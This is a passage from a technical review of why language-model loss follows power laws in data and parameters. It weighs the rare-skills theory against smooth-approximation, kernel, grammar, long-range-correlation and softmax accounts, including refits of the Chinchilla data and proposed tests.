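A language model's skills aren't known in advance, so Michaud and colleagues looked for them in the gradients, which show how each parameter would have to change to improve a given prediction. If two predictions rely on the same part of the network, their gradients should point in similar directions. The method has five steps.

1. Choose tokens that the model predicts well. Michaud and colleagues used the smallest Pythia model, with 19 million non-embedding parameters, and took 10,000 tokens to which it gave a probability of at least 90%. A model that predicts a token badly may not have the necessary skill. They also left out tokens that the model could have copied from a repeated phrase earlier in the text.
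2. Calculate the gradient of the loss on each token, using only the parameters in the attention and feed-forward layers, and scale it to length 1.
3. Compare every pair of gradients. The inner product $C$ of two scaled gradients is the cosine of the angle between them, and $1 - \arccos(C)/\pi$ turns it into a similarity of 1 for the same direction, 0.5 for perpendicular directions and 0 for opposite ones.
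4. Divide the tokens into a chosen number of groups with spectral clustering, an algorithm that treats similarities as the strengths of links in a network and looks for tightly linked groups.
5. Sort the groups by size and plot size against rank on logarithmic scales. If each group is a skill and the sample is representative, the slope is $-(1+\alpha)$.

Many of the 400 groups made sense, though not all. Most contained predictions of a single token, usually in similar circumstances. One more abstract group consisted of continuations of numerical sequences, so the predicted tokens were different numbers. In a second model, trained on simple children's stories, one group contained predictions of the comma after phrases such as "One day".

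The theory also predicts the slope, because the parameter exponent should equal $\alpha$. The average loss of the six smaller Pythia models fell with an exponent of 0.083, so the group sizes should fall with a slope of about $-1.08$. Michaud and colleagues left out the largest model, which did not fit the trend. They did not know how many groups to specify, so they tried many numbers and measured the slope along the common edge, or envelope, of the resulting curves. The slope was $-1.24$ between ranks 100 and 1,000.

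### How much the clusters can show

The difference of 0.16 is within the method's uncertainty, which Michaud and colleagues estimate to be at least 0.2. They based this estimate on simulated gradients for 1,000 skills of known frequency, with random noise added. The envelope's slope rose and fell with the true exponent but differed from it by around 0.2.

They also ran a control on multitask sparse parity, where the correct answer is known. They applied the method to a trained network and 10,000 test examples, whose puzzle frequencies had a true slope of $-1.4$. The method returned about $-1.1$, which is too flat, even though the skills in this task are cleanly separated. Gradients from the same puzzle were clearly more similar on average than gradients from different puzzles, so the method found the structure but got the frequencies wrong. The measured slope for language was already steeper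 than expected, and if the method has the same bias on text, the true slope there is about $-1.5$, well away from the expected value.

An uncertainty of 0.2 in the slope barely constrains the data exponent. A slope of $-1.24 \pm 0.2$ means an $\alpha$ between 0.04 and 0.44, and so a data exponent between 0.04 and 0.31. Halving the reducible loss would then take anywhere from ten times to 67 million times as much data. To predict a data exponent near 0.08 to within 10%, we would need to know the slope to within 0.009, more than twenty times as precisely.

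The sample is also small for the ranks that matter. If $\alpha$ were 0.083, a random sample of 10,000 tokens would contain, on average, about five examples of the skill at rank 100 and less than half an example of the skill at rank 1,000. More than half of the tokens would require skills rarer than the one at rank 1,000. The clustering algorithm must still assign those tokens to groups, so the sizes of small groups partly reflect how it does so. Choosing only tokens that a small model predicts well reduces this problem, because such a model should have mostly common skills, but the sample is then no longer typical of the text.

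The expected slope is itself uncertain. Michaud and colleagues fitted the six Pythia losses with a power law that had no floor. Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov (2026), in *On the origin of neural scaling laws*, refitted the same losses with a floor, which nearly doubled the exponent and reduced the mean squared error of the fit almost tenfold. This moves the expected slope to about $-1.16$, closer to the measured $-1.24$. But the method's uncertainty of 0.2 is too large to distinguish between the two expected slopes, so the closer match adds little support.

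The clustering result is best treated as a test that the power-law hypothesis passed but could have failed. Group sizes that were all equal, or that fell off exponentially, would have counted against the hypothesis. The result is still weak evidence, since some of the curves did not look like clean power laws, and noise in the simulation produced similar distortions.

Newer work has improved the search for skills more than the measurement of their frequencies. *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training* (2025) groups tokens by how their loss changes during training. Grouping by the ordinary loss curves found only one simple skill, continuing a multi-token noun. A method called POLCA first splits each loss curve into contributions from different directions in parameter space. It found a similar skill and several others that grouping by the ordinary curves had missed. To get an exponent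 from these groups, we would also need to count how often each skill is used in a large, representative sample of text.

Liu, Sun and colleagues point out that skills discovered after training often don't correspond to anything a person can interpret. They chose simple tasks in advance, which makes the skills clear but doesn't measure how often text requires them. *Deriving Neural Scaling Laws from the statistics of natural language* (2026) relates the power law in test error directly to two intrinsic properties of natural language, without identifying individual skills. If properties of the text are enough to predict the exponent, we may not need a list of skills for forecasting, though we would still need one to test the rare-skills explanation.

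### Comparing parameter and data exponents

We can test the theory without finding any skills by comparing two scaling laws. If the parameter exponent $\alpha_N$ equals $\alpha$, the data exponent should be

$$\beta = \frac{\alpha_N}{1+\alpha_N},$$

which is always smaller than $\alpha_N$. The table applies this formula to several sets of measurements on language models. "Standard" and "μP" are two ways of setting the initial parameters and learning rates of networks of different widths.

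| Fit | Parameter exponent | Measured data exponent | Predicted data exponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kaplan and colleagues, no floor | 0.076 | 0.095 | 0.071 |
| Original Chinchilla fit, floor 1.69 | 0.339 | 0.285 | 0.253 |
| Corrected Chinchilla fit, floor 1.82 | 0.348 | 0.366 | 0.258 |
| Barkeshli and colleagues, two layers, standard | 0.354 | 0.511 | 0.261 |
| Barkeshli and colleagues, two layers, μP | 0.501 | 0.408 | 0.334 |
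| Barkeshli and colleagues, four layers, μP | 0.506 | 0.362 | 0.336 |

The measured data exponent is larger than predicted in all six rows, and in three of them it is also larger than the parameter exponent. Kaplan and colleagues obtained their data exponent from training sets of 22 million to 23 billion tokens, with early stopping. It is larger than their parameter exponent, whereas the theory predicts a smaller one.

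The original Chinchilla fit looked more favourable to the model of Michaud and colleagues, who noted in 2023 that its exponents were slightly closer to their prediction than to the equal exponents that some other theories predict. They also plotted exponents from many earlier studies and judged the results too messy to support or contradict their model.

That favourable comparison relied on a faulty fit. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) reconstructed 240 of the training runs from the positions and colours of points in a published figure. When they fitted the same formula to these runs, the parameter exponent hardly changed, but the data exponent rose from 0.285 to 0.366. The Chinchilla team then confirmed that the original fit was wrong because they had averaged the errors over all runs instead of adding them up. This made the numbers so small that the optimizer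 stopped before finding the best fit. The faulty fit also implied an optimal ratio of about 70 training tokens per parameter, whereas the corrected fit supports the ratio of 20 that the team had used to train Chinchilla.

Besiroglu and colleagues give a standard error of 0.02 for each exponent. If these errors are independent, the corrected data exponent is more than four standard errors above the predicted 0.258. It is statistically indistinguishable from the parameter exponent. Barkeshli and colleagues separately fitted the same reconstructed data and got exponents of 0.347 and 0.367.

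They also trained new models on educational web text. Their two-layer transformers read only 100 tokens at a time but reproduced much of what earlier studies had found. With the standard setup, the data exponent was nearly twice the predicted value. With μP, shorter texts and smaller batches, the order of the exponents reversed, and the four-layer result of 0.362 came close to the predicted 0.336. These results are averages over several fits, and the exponents had a standard deviation of about 0.1, so the close match may be luck. The comparison does show that the training setup can change which exponent is larger, even on the same text.

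### Why the comparison is hard to interpret

These results count against the formula in its simplest form, but the theory could accommodate them in several ways. The first is to distinguish the amount of data from training time. The Chinchilla models and those of Barkeshli and colleagues made a single pass over their data, so more data also meant more training steps. Liu, Liu and colleagues observe that the model of Michaud and colleagues usually underestimates the exponent for steps. In their own Domino model, the step exponent equals the parameter exponent. This equality is consistent with the corrected Chinchilla fit, but not with the pair 0.354 and 0.511.

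Pythia deviates in the opposite direction. We would expect a step exponent of 0.077 from its parameter exponent of 0.083, but Michaud and colleagues measured values between 0.037 and 0.06 over the course of training. Part of the gap may come from using unfinished runs. A model halfway through a long run still has a high learning rate, so its loss is higher than it would be if training had been planned to end there.

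The parameter exponent would also be smaller than $\alpha$ if, as Zou and colleagues assume, the number of skills a model can hold grows only as $N^\gamma$. Each row of the table then fits the theory exactly with its own $\gamma$, between 0.34 and 0.89. But because we chose these values to make the exponents agree, the fit doesn't test the theory. To test it, we would need to measure $\gamma$ separately, for instance by counting how many facts models of different sizes can store. The good fit of the SoftQ law in *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* doesn't test the relation either, because the law assumes it.

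The result also depends on which parameters we count. Kaplan and colleagues left out the embedding parameters, which give each token in the vocabulary its own vector. Their smallest model had 768 other parameters. By their formula, that fits a single layer of width 8, whose embeddings would add about 400,000 parameters for a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. Their largest model had about 1.5 billion parameters without the embeddings and 1.6 billion with them. Model size therefore grew about two-million-fold without the embeddings but only 3,900-fold with them. For the same total fall in loss, the average parameter exponent is about 0.13 if we include the embeddings, instead of 0.076. The data exponent of 0.095 is then smaller than the parameter exponent, as the theory requires, and somewhat below the predicted 0.12.

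This difference in counting is also a major reason why Kaplan and colleagues recommended larger models than the Chinchilla team did. *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (2024) assumes the Chinchilla law is true, simulates losses for models as small as those in the earlier study, leaves out the embeddings, and fits a new power law. Barkeshli and colleagues saw the effect in their experiments. The best model size grew as compute to the power 0.74 when they left out embeddings, close to the 0.73 of Kaplan and colleagues. When they included embeddings, the best model size and amount of data grew at nearly equal rates.

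### How the floor and the fitting range change an exponent

Fitted exponents for language range from below 0.1 to above 0.5 largely because of how researchers treat the floor. To see the size of the effect, suppose that the loss of a very large model follows the corrected Chinchilla curve exactly:

$$L(D) = 1.8172 + 2085\,D^{-0.3658}.$$

Over the range of the Chinchilla runs, the loss falls from 2.408 nats at 5 billion tokens to 1.927 nats at 500 billion. We pretend not to know the floor, subtract a guess from both losses, and calculate the slope between the two points on a log-log plot. The last column gives the frequency exponent, calculated from the slope with $\alpha = \beta/(1-\beta)$.

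| Assumed floor | Apparent data exponent | Implied $\alpha$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 1.69 | 0.24 | 0.32 |
| 1.82 (correct) | 0.37 | 0.58 |
| 1.90 | 0.64 | 1.77 |

If the floor is too low, the exponent will be too small, and vice versa. Raising the floor by 0.08 nats changes the exponent more than lowering it by 0.13, because the reducible loss at 500 billion tokens is only 0.11 nats and raising the floor removes most of it. The original Chinchilla fit likewise has a lower floor and a smaller data exponent than the corrected fit.

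If the fit has no floor, the exponent also depends on the range of the data. Over the range that Kaplan and colleagues used, from 22 million to 23 billion tokens, the loss on this curve falls from 6.12 to 2.16 nats, which gives an apparent exponent of 0.15. That is three times the value for the range of the Chinchilla runs, although the curve is the same. Ignoring the floor distorts the exponent less when training sets are small, because most of the loss is then reducible. We should therefore expect exponents from fits without a floor to shrink as researchers train on more data, even if the scaling law stays the same.

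Fitting the floor and the exponent together removes this error, although a narrow range of data may not be enough to distinguish their effects. Barkeshli and colleagues still recommend the joint fit, because fitting a straight line to the reducible loss requires a very accurate estimate of the floor, which is rarely available beforehand. They also compared their power laws with exponential curves that have the same number of constants. For loss as a function of data, the power law's mean squared error was usually 50 to 100 times smaller.

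A fitted exponent can depend on which data points are included, even when the fit is good. Barkeshli and colleagues found this dependence in nearly all their fitted constants and in those for the Chinchilla data. The usual confidence intervals don't capture it because they come from repeating the fit with random changes to the same points, without changing the range. The Chinchilla exponent also varied with model size, which a single exponent for all sizes hides. Separate fits for each size gave data exponents from roughly 0.3 to 0.6, with an average of 0.41 after they removed two outliers.

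To test the rare-skills theory, we should fit the floor and the exponent together, then repeat the fit without the smallest training sets and again without the largest. If the exponent drifts steadily, the points do not follow a single power law with a floor. The finite list of parity puzzles is one possible cause. The spread between these fits is a more realistic error bar than the interval from any one of them, and it matters more after conversion to $\alpha$ because the formula magnifies errors. In the Chinchilla fit, stopping the optimizer too early changed the data exponent by only 0.08, but correcting this moves the implied $\alpha$ from 0.40 to 0.58 and lowers the amount of data needed to halve the reducible loss from 11 times the original training set to less than 7 times.

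## Ruling out other causes of a power law

We cannot tell what causes a power law just from a straight line on log-log axes. *Exact Scaling Laws for a Random-Features Bigram Model* (2026) points out that too few observations, a restricted representation or unfinished training can produce similar learning curves. Even when data is clearly what limits performance, several theories predict a power law without assuming a list of rare skills. Each has its own formula for the data exponent, and most make further predictions that we can check.

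### Smooth approximation

The price of a house changes smoothly with its size and age, so we can estimate it from the prices of similar houses. The more sales we know about, the closer the best match will be. *A Neural Scaling Law from the Dimension of the Data Manifold* (Sharma and Kaplan, 2020) proposed that larger networks improve for a similar reason, and *Explaining Neural Scaling Laws* (Bahri, Dyer and colleagues, 2021) extended the idea to data.

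The exponent depends on the intrinsic dimension $d$, the number of independent ways in which the data varies once the network has discarded irrelevant details. If $D$ examples fill a $d$-dimensional space evenly, the distance from a new point to its nearest neighbour shrinks as $D^{-1/d}$. A network with ReLU units, a common and simple type, computes a function that consists of many flat pieces. The error of a flat piece grows with the square of its width, and both squared error and cross-entropy square that error again. Hence

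$$L - L_\infty \;\propto\; D^{-4/d}.$$

A small exponent therefore means high-dimensional data. With $d = 40$, the exponent is 0.1, and halving the distance between neighbours takes about a trillion ($2^{40}$) times as many examples.

The formula works well on artificial data. Sharma and Kaplan used a random "teacher" network with 2 to 19 inputs to label examples, then trained other networks to imitate it. The exponents for model size closely followed $4/d$, and Bahri and colleagues found the same for dataset size.

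The theory has been much less successful for language. Kaplan and colleagues' parameter exponent of 0.076 implies a dimension of about 53, but Sharma and Kaplan measured a dimension of at least 90 in the last layer of a GPT model. The corrected Chinchilla exponent of 0.348 implies a dimension of only 11 or 12, which is even further from the measured value. Neither result refutes the theory, because $4/d$ is, strictly speaking, only a lower bound on the exponent. For example, if a task splits into independent parts, only the dimension of the most complex part affects the exponent. But the bound is too loose to predict the exponent for text.

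The theory does better at predicting how the exponents relate. Dividing the space among $N$ parameters instead of $D$ examples also gives an exponent of $4/d$, so the parameter and data exponents should be equal. They are nearly equal in the corrected Chinchilla fit.

Bahri and colleagues also grouped the 100 classes of CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs, into broader categories, and the data exponent did not visibly change. Hutter's table also gives the same exponent for any labels, so this result fits both theories. When they added random noise to the images in a similar collection, it had a strong effect on the exponent. That slightly favours smooth approximation, since noise adds new ways for images to vary. In the rare-skills theory, noise changes the exponent only if it makes rare skills disproportionately hard to learn.

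### Kernel and linear models

A linear model predicts by adding up fixed features of the input with adjustable weights. Very wide neural networks trained with small learning rates behave like such models, which researchers analyse with a function called a kernel. What matters is the spectrum, which lists how much the features vary in each independent direction, from the strongest to the weakest. Bahri and colleagues consider a spectrum that falls as $i^{-(1+\alpha)}$, where $i$ is the rank of the direction, and find

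$$L(D) \propto D^{-\alpha}, \qquad L(N) \propto N^{-\alpha}.$$

The spectrum corresponds to the skill frequencies. When a model has learned the $n$ strongest directions, its loss is the sum of the rest of the spectrum, which is proportional to $n^{-\alpha}$, as for skills. The parameter exponents are therefore the same, but the data exponent is $\alpha$ for the spectrum and $\alpha/(1+\alpha)$ for skills.

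To see why they differ, we can write Hutter's table as a linear model whose input is a row of zeros with a single 1 at the position of the example's skill. The average square of feature $k$ is then $p_k$. If the features are instead normally distributed with the same average squares, each example has a component in every direction, so $D$ examples supply $D$ equations about all the directions, and the model can fit roughly the $D$ strongest. In the table, each example is informative about only one skill, and most examples repeat common skills. With $\alpha = 1$ and $D = 10{,}000$, the model with normal features reaches about rank 10,000 and the table about rank 78.

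A power-law spectrum is therefore not enough to predict the data exponent. We also need to know whether each example gives information about many directions or only one. When $\alpha$ is 0.1, however, the two formulas give exponents of 0.1 and 0.091, which are too close to distinguish with current measurements.

Kernel theory is partly the smooth-approximation theory in another form, since the kernel's smoothness and the data's dimension limit how slowly the spectrum can fall. Its main weakness as an account of language models is that its features stay fixed, whereas language models learn theirs during training.

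Bahri and colleagues also describe a power law that needs no special structure in the data. If a model has far more training examples than parameters, the gap between its loss and the lowest loss it can reach shrinks as $1/D$, because the random error from sampling shrinks at that rate. They confirmed an exponent of 1 in networks with about a thousand parameters. This explanation therefore can't account for an exponent well below 1.

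### Brill's combined model

*Neural Scaling Laws Rooted in the Data Distribution* (Brill, 2024) derives both skills and smooth approximation from one model of data. Brill represents every possible input as a point on a high-dimensional grid and connects two neighbouring points if the same function gives the right answer at both. He places these connections at random, so the grid can be analysed with percolation theory, the mathematics of how randomly connected points form clusters.

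Each cluster acts as a skill. Its frequency is proportional to its size, and within the cluster the network has to approximate a smooth function. If connections are dense, one giant cluster dominates and the smooth-approximation theory applies. At a critical density there are many separate clusters, and their sizes follow a power law. The reducible loss is then approximately

$$L - L_\infty \;\approx\; a_1\,D^{-\alpha/(1+\alpha)} + a_2\,D^{-c/d},$$

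where $d$ is the dimension of a cluster, $c$ depends on how well the model approximates functions (4 for a typical ReLU network), and $a_1$ and $a_2$ are constants. The term with the smaller exponent dominates in the long run. If clusters are easy to learn, the loss comes mostly from clusters that the training set missed. If they are hard, it comes mostly from imperfect approximation of common ones.

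Brill also predicts that $\alpha = 1$ for all high-dimensional data near the critical density, which implies a data exponent of 0.5. Since Chinchilla's exponent was lower, at 0.37, Brill suggests that language models could still become more efficient with data.

This prediction appears to rest on a mistake in ranking the clusters. At the critical density, the number of clusters of size $s$ is proportional to $s^{-5/2}$. The number of clusters of size $s$ or larger is therefore proportional to $s^{-3/2}$, so the cluster at rank $k$ has a size proportional to $k^{-2/3}$. Brill instead uses the probability that a random point belongs to a cluster of size $s$ or larger, which is proportional to $s^{-1/2}$ and gives a size proportional to $k^{-2}$. The correct ranking corresponds to $\alpha = -1/3$, where the skill formula no longer applies. Most points would lie in tiny clusters, and a learner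 would have to train on several per cent of all possible inputs to encounter the clusters that contain half of them.

Brill's simulations matched the predicted curves, but they could not reveal this problem because Brill grew each cluster outwards from a starting point, which favours large clusters in the same way as the ranking does. The two-term formula still holds, because Brill derives it for any positive $\alpha$. It shows how skills and smooth approximation can coexist, but it does not explain the value of $\alpha$.

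### Hierarchical grammars

In *Learning curves theory for hierarchically compositional data with power-law distributed features*, Cagnetta, Kang and Wyart studied how rare rules interact with hierarchical structure, such as that of sentences made of phrases made of words. They generated strings from an artificial grammar with $L$ levels. A rule replaces a single starting symbol with $s$ new symbols, further rules replace each of those, and so on down to the visible tokens. Each level has $v$ symbols, and each symbol has $m$ rules. At one level they gave the rule of rank $k$ a probability proportional to $k^{-(1+\alpha)}$, and they made all rules equally likely at the other levels.

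The first task was classification, in which a network sees the whole string and has to name the symbol at the top. If all rules are equally likely, the network learns them at about the same time, once it has around $v\,m^L$ examples, and the error drops in a single step. With power-law rules at one level, a rule of probability $f_k$ takes about $v\,m^{L-1}/f_k$ examples, and the error becomes

$$s^{L-1}\left(\frac{D}{v\,m^{L-1}}\right)^{-\alpha/(1+\alpha)}.$$

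Like the example threshold $\tau$, the quantity $v\,m^{L-1}$ delays the start of the power law without changing its slope. With 25 symbols and 25 rules per symbol, it is 625 for two levels and 15,625 for three. The factor $s^{L-1}$ appears because the network has to decode every group of tokens in the string, just as the error rate is several times higher on questions that need several skills. Convolutional networks trained on these strings followed the predicted curves for different values of $\alpha$ and $m$.

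This is good evidence for the rare-skills exponent because the networks couldn't succeed by memorising. Almost every string is new, so they had to learn rules and combine them.

The second task was to predict the last token from the ones before it, which is closer to what language models do. In this task, the slope did not depend on the rule frequencies. The last token is strongly correlated with tokens in the same low-level phrase, but only weakly with tokens in distant parts of the string. In a small sample, chance fluctuations hide the weak correlations. As the data grows, correlations over longer distances become detectable, so the network learns to use more of the context and its predictions improve.

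The grammar determines how quickly this happens. Making use of one more level takes $m^2$ times as much data and divides the remaining reducible loss by $v^{s-1}/m$, so the data exponent is

$$\beta = \frac{\log(v^{s-1}/m)}{2\log m}.$$

In the main experiment, each of the 32 symbols had 8 rules, and each rule produced a pair of symbols. Learning each new level then takes 64 times as much data and cuts the remaining loss to a quarter, which gives an exponent of $1/3$. Cagnetta, Kang and Wyart trained transformers on grammars that ranged from equally likely rules to a single rule per symbol at the lowest level, and all the loss curves approached the same slope.

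Rare rules still take more data to learn, but they delay every level by the same factor, so they affect the floor and the details of the curve but not the spacing of the levels. However, in a grammar with only one level, where a small transformer could only memorise pairs, the loss did fall with exponent $\alpha/(1+\alpha)$.

This result directly challenges the rare-skills account of language models, since it comes from the task they are trained on. Its main limitation is that each symbol had only eight rules, so there was no long tail of rare ones. With many more rules, the unlearned ones might add a term that falls as $D^{-\alpha/(1+\alpha)}$, which would determine the slope if it fell more slowly than the other term. The grammar also uses the same tree structure for every string, while real sentences vary in structure.

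### Predicting the exponent from text

Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues then applied the same mechanism to real text in *Deriving Neural Scaling Laws from the statistics of natural language*. Their prediction uses two measurable properties of a corpus:

- The strength of the correlation between two tokens $n$ positions apart falls as $n^{-b}$.
- The uncertainty about the next token, given the previous $n$ tokens, approaches its floor as $n^{-g}$.

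In a corpus of $D$ tokens, chance fluctuations in a measured correlation have a size of about $D^{-1/2}$. A correlation at distance $n$ is detectable only if it is larger than this, so the longest useful distance grows as $D^{1/(2b)}$. Substituting this distance into the second law gives

$$L - L_\infty \;\propto\; D^{-g/(2b)}.$$

For TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories written by language models, the measured values were $g = 0.325$ and $b = 0.88$. The predicted data exponent is therefore 0.185, and ten times as much data should make the useful context 3.7 times as long. For WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles, the values were 0.265 and 0.94, which give a predicted exponent of 0.141. The learning curves of transformers trained from scratch were consistent with both predictions. Rescaling the loss at each context length by the predicted amounts made the curves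 for different lengths nearly coincide.

The formula has an advantage over the rare-skills theory because it needs no list of skills and no constants fitted to the learning curve. However, it assumes that once a distance becomes usable, the model quickly learns everything useful within it. The researchers checked this assumption on TinyStories for contexts of up to 12 tokens. Even their largest datasets made only a few tens of tokens usable, so the tests cover distances of a few sentences at most. In WikiText, the correlations followed one power law at short distances and another at long ones, and the prediction used only the short-distance exponent.

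The comparison also appears to omit the floor from both the estimate of $g$ and the measured slope of the loss curve. The predicted and measured values can therefore agree but still differ from the exponent of a fit that includes a floor.

*Large language models and the entropy of English* (2025) supports the premise that distant context is useful. Across four models, uncertainty about the next part of an English text kept falling over the full range of context lengths tested. This result is also consistent with the rare-skills account. If the random bits in the Santa Fe process differ from one document to the next, a longer context is more likely to contain the bit that the next token needs, so uncertainty falls as $n^{-\alpha/(1+\alpha)}$. Dębowski derives scaling laws from this fall without assuming that correlations weaken with distance. In the Santa Fe process they do not weaken, so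 measuring how correlations change with distance helps to distinguish the two accounts.

### Power laws from data without power laws

Barkeshli and colleagues trained two-layer transformers on random walks. They connected 8,192 points at random with about 53,000 links and generated sequences by repeatedly moving from a point to a neighbour chosen uniformly at random. The points appeared about equally often, and nothing in the data followed a power law. The loss still fell as a power law, with a data exponent of 0.75. An exponential fit had about 24 times the squared error.

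Making the moves unequally likely changed the exponent only from 0.75 to 0.74. Results were also similar for a network in which the number of links per point followed a power law. The loss can therefore follow a power law even when the data does not, although 0.75 is well above most exponents for language.

The rare-skills theory doesn't explain this exponent, because it predicts an exponential fall when skills are equally common and there is no noise. The next step in a walk is random, so a learner has to estimate probabilities, and estimating them by counting moves would give an exponent of 1. The transformers made only one pass over the data, so slow training may have lowered their exponent.

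The same study trained transformers on sequences that matched English only in the frequencies of adjacent token pairs. The data exponent was 0.55, close to the 0.51 for its two-layer transformers trained on real English with the standard setup. Only the last token helps to predict the next one in these sequences, so a power law doesn't require long-range correlations either.

### Width, depth and the softmax function

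The explanations so far attribute the exponent to the data or to the task. In *Neural Scaling Laws Trilogy*, which combines three earlier papers, Yizhou Liu attributes it to the architecture and training of language models instead. The formula adds a separate term for width $m$ (the number of values the model uses to represent a token), depth $\ell$ (the number of layers) and training time $T$:

$$L = L_0 + \frac{c_m}{m} + \frac{c_\ell}{\ell} + \frac{c_T}{T^{1/3}}.$$

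The width term comes from superposition. A language model represents more features than it has dimensions, so their directions overlap and interfere, and the resulting loss falls as $1/m$. The depth term arises because many layers make similar small corrections, and averaging over $\ell$ of them reduces the error as $1/\ell$. The number of parameters $N$ is roughly proportional to $m^2\ell$. If width and depth grow in proportion, $N$ grows as $m^3$, so the loss falls as $N^{-1/3}$.

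The time term comes from softmax, the function that turns a model's raw scores, called logits, into probabilities. *Universal One-third Time Scaling in Learning Peaked Distributions* (2026) shows that softmax and cross-entropy produce the exponent $1/3$ when a few tokens have most of the probability. We can reproduce the exponent with a rough argument. Suppose that the model already ranks the tokens correctly and only has to increase the overall scale $\lambda$ of its logits. The remaining loss comes mostly from contexts in which the top two logits are still close together, and the share of such contexts is proportional to $1/\lambda$. Gradient descent increases $\lambda$ at a rate equal to the slope of the loss, so

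$$\frac{d\lambda}{dT} \propto \frac{1}{\lambda^2}, \qquad \lambda \propto T^{1/3}, \qquad L - L_0 \propto T^{-1/3}.$$

In a single pass over fresh data, training time is roughly proportional to the number of examples, so the data exponent is also $1/3$. The calculation does not depend on the skill frequencies.

Liu fitted the formula to about 200 of the reconstructed Chinchilla runs and found exponents of 0.98 for width, 1.2 for depth and 0.30 for data, each close to its predicted value. The data exponent has a standard error of 0.01, so it is too far from $1/3$ to be explained by chance. Liu attributes the difference to variation in learning rate, which makes the number of examples an imperfect measure of training time. The exponents for the Pythia models were close to $1/3$ when the measure of training time accounted for the learning rate.

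The one-third law applies only in an intermediate stage of training, which a model may not reach if its learning rate is too low. *Emergent One-Third Scaling Law as Attention Tries to Concentrate* (2026) found that language models' losses fell with exponents close to $1/3$. But the logits grew at the predicted rate in some attention heads, which select the earlier tokens to use, and not in the output layer. The mechanism may therefore operate in a different part of the network than in the simple argument.

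More importantly, the softmax account describes how loss depends on training time, not on the amount of unique data. Liu argues that adding training steps matters more than adding new text, provided the data is good and varied enough. But the benefit of repeating a small corpus eventually runs out, as *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* found, while new text lowers the loss further. The softmax account doesn't explain how the best achievable loss depends on the size of a fixed corpus. It may explain the Chinchilla exponent, which comes from single-pass training, without contradicting the rare-skills formula for a fixed training set.

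### Tests that separate the accounts

| Account | Data exponent | Parameter exponent | Observation that would support it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rare skills | $\alpha/(1+\alpha)$ | $\alpha$ | Slope changes with skill frequencies |
| Smooth approximation | $4/d$ | $4/d$ | Slope changes with the dimension of the data |
| Kernel models | $\alpha$, from the spectrum | $\alpha$ | Slope follows the spectrum of fixed features |
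| Long-range correlations | $g/(2b)$ | No prediction | Useful context lengthens as data grows |
| Softmax | $1/3$ in a single pass | $1/3$ for a well-proportioned model | Same slope for very different data |

Changing the skill frequencies and measuring the slope is the most direct test, and researchers have run several versions of it.

| Experiment | Change | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Parity puzzles (Michaud and colleagues) | Frequency exponent | Number of puzzles learned roughly as predicted, but loss too steep when $\alpha$ was small |
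| Classification with a grammar (Cagnetta, Kang and Wyart) | Frequency exponent of the rules | Slope changed as predicted |
| Next-token prediction with a grammar (Cagnetta, Kang and Wyart) | From equally likely rules to a single rule | Slope stayed the same |
| Random walks (Barkeshli and colleagues) | From equal to unequal moves | Exponent changed from 0.75 to 0.74 |

The slope changed with the frequencies when the task was to recognise separate rules or puzzles, but not when it was to predict the next token. However, the next-token experiments used lists of rules that were short or had no power-law tail. None of these experiments used natural text. A stronger test would add invented facts to ordinary text in several corpora, each with a different frequency exponent and a tail of many thousands of rare facts. If the slope were the same across corpora even for the loss on those facts, the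 rare-skills formula would be wrong for language models.

Measuring loss separately for skills of different frequencies is a more detailed test, because the theory predicts which skills improve next. If one example is enough to learn a skill and $\alpha = 0.1$, about 92% of the gain from slightly more data should come from skills expected to appear between 0.1 and 5 times in the current training set. If learning a skill takes 100 examples, about 95% should come from skills expected to appear 80 to 120 times. The rival theories don't predict that the gain would be concentrated in such a narrow range of frequencies.

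The evidence tests only part of this prediction. Networks that played Connect Four judged rare positions less accurately than common ones, and language models recall rare facts less reliably. These results show that frequency matters, but not how much of the improvement comes from rare skills. Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues did the corresponding analysis for context length, and it supported their theory. Sorting the same tokens by the frequency of the fact they require and by the distance to the useful context would allow a direct comparison of the two explanations.

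Sudden gains on single skills are weaker evidence. They are common in parity puzzles, but the Pythia models' predictions of most tokens improved over several model sizes. Gradual improvement is compatible with the rare-skills theory, since Brill expects networks to learn many skills gradually and in parallel. Jumps don't establish the theory either, because they also occur when a model is trained on a grammar whose rules are equally common. The timing of the jumps is more informative. If all skills need the same number of examples, a skill half as common as another should appear at twice the training set size. The five equally hard parity puzzles of Nam and colleagues roughly followed this pattern.
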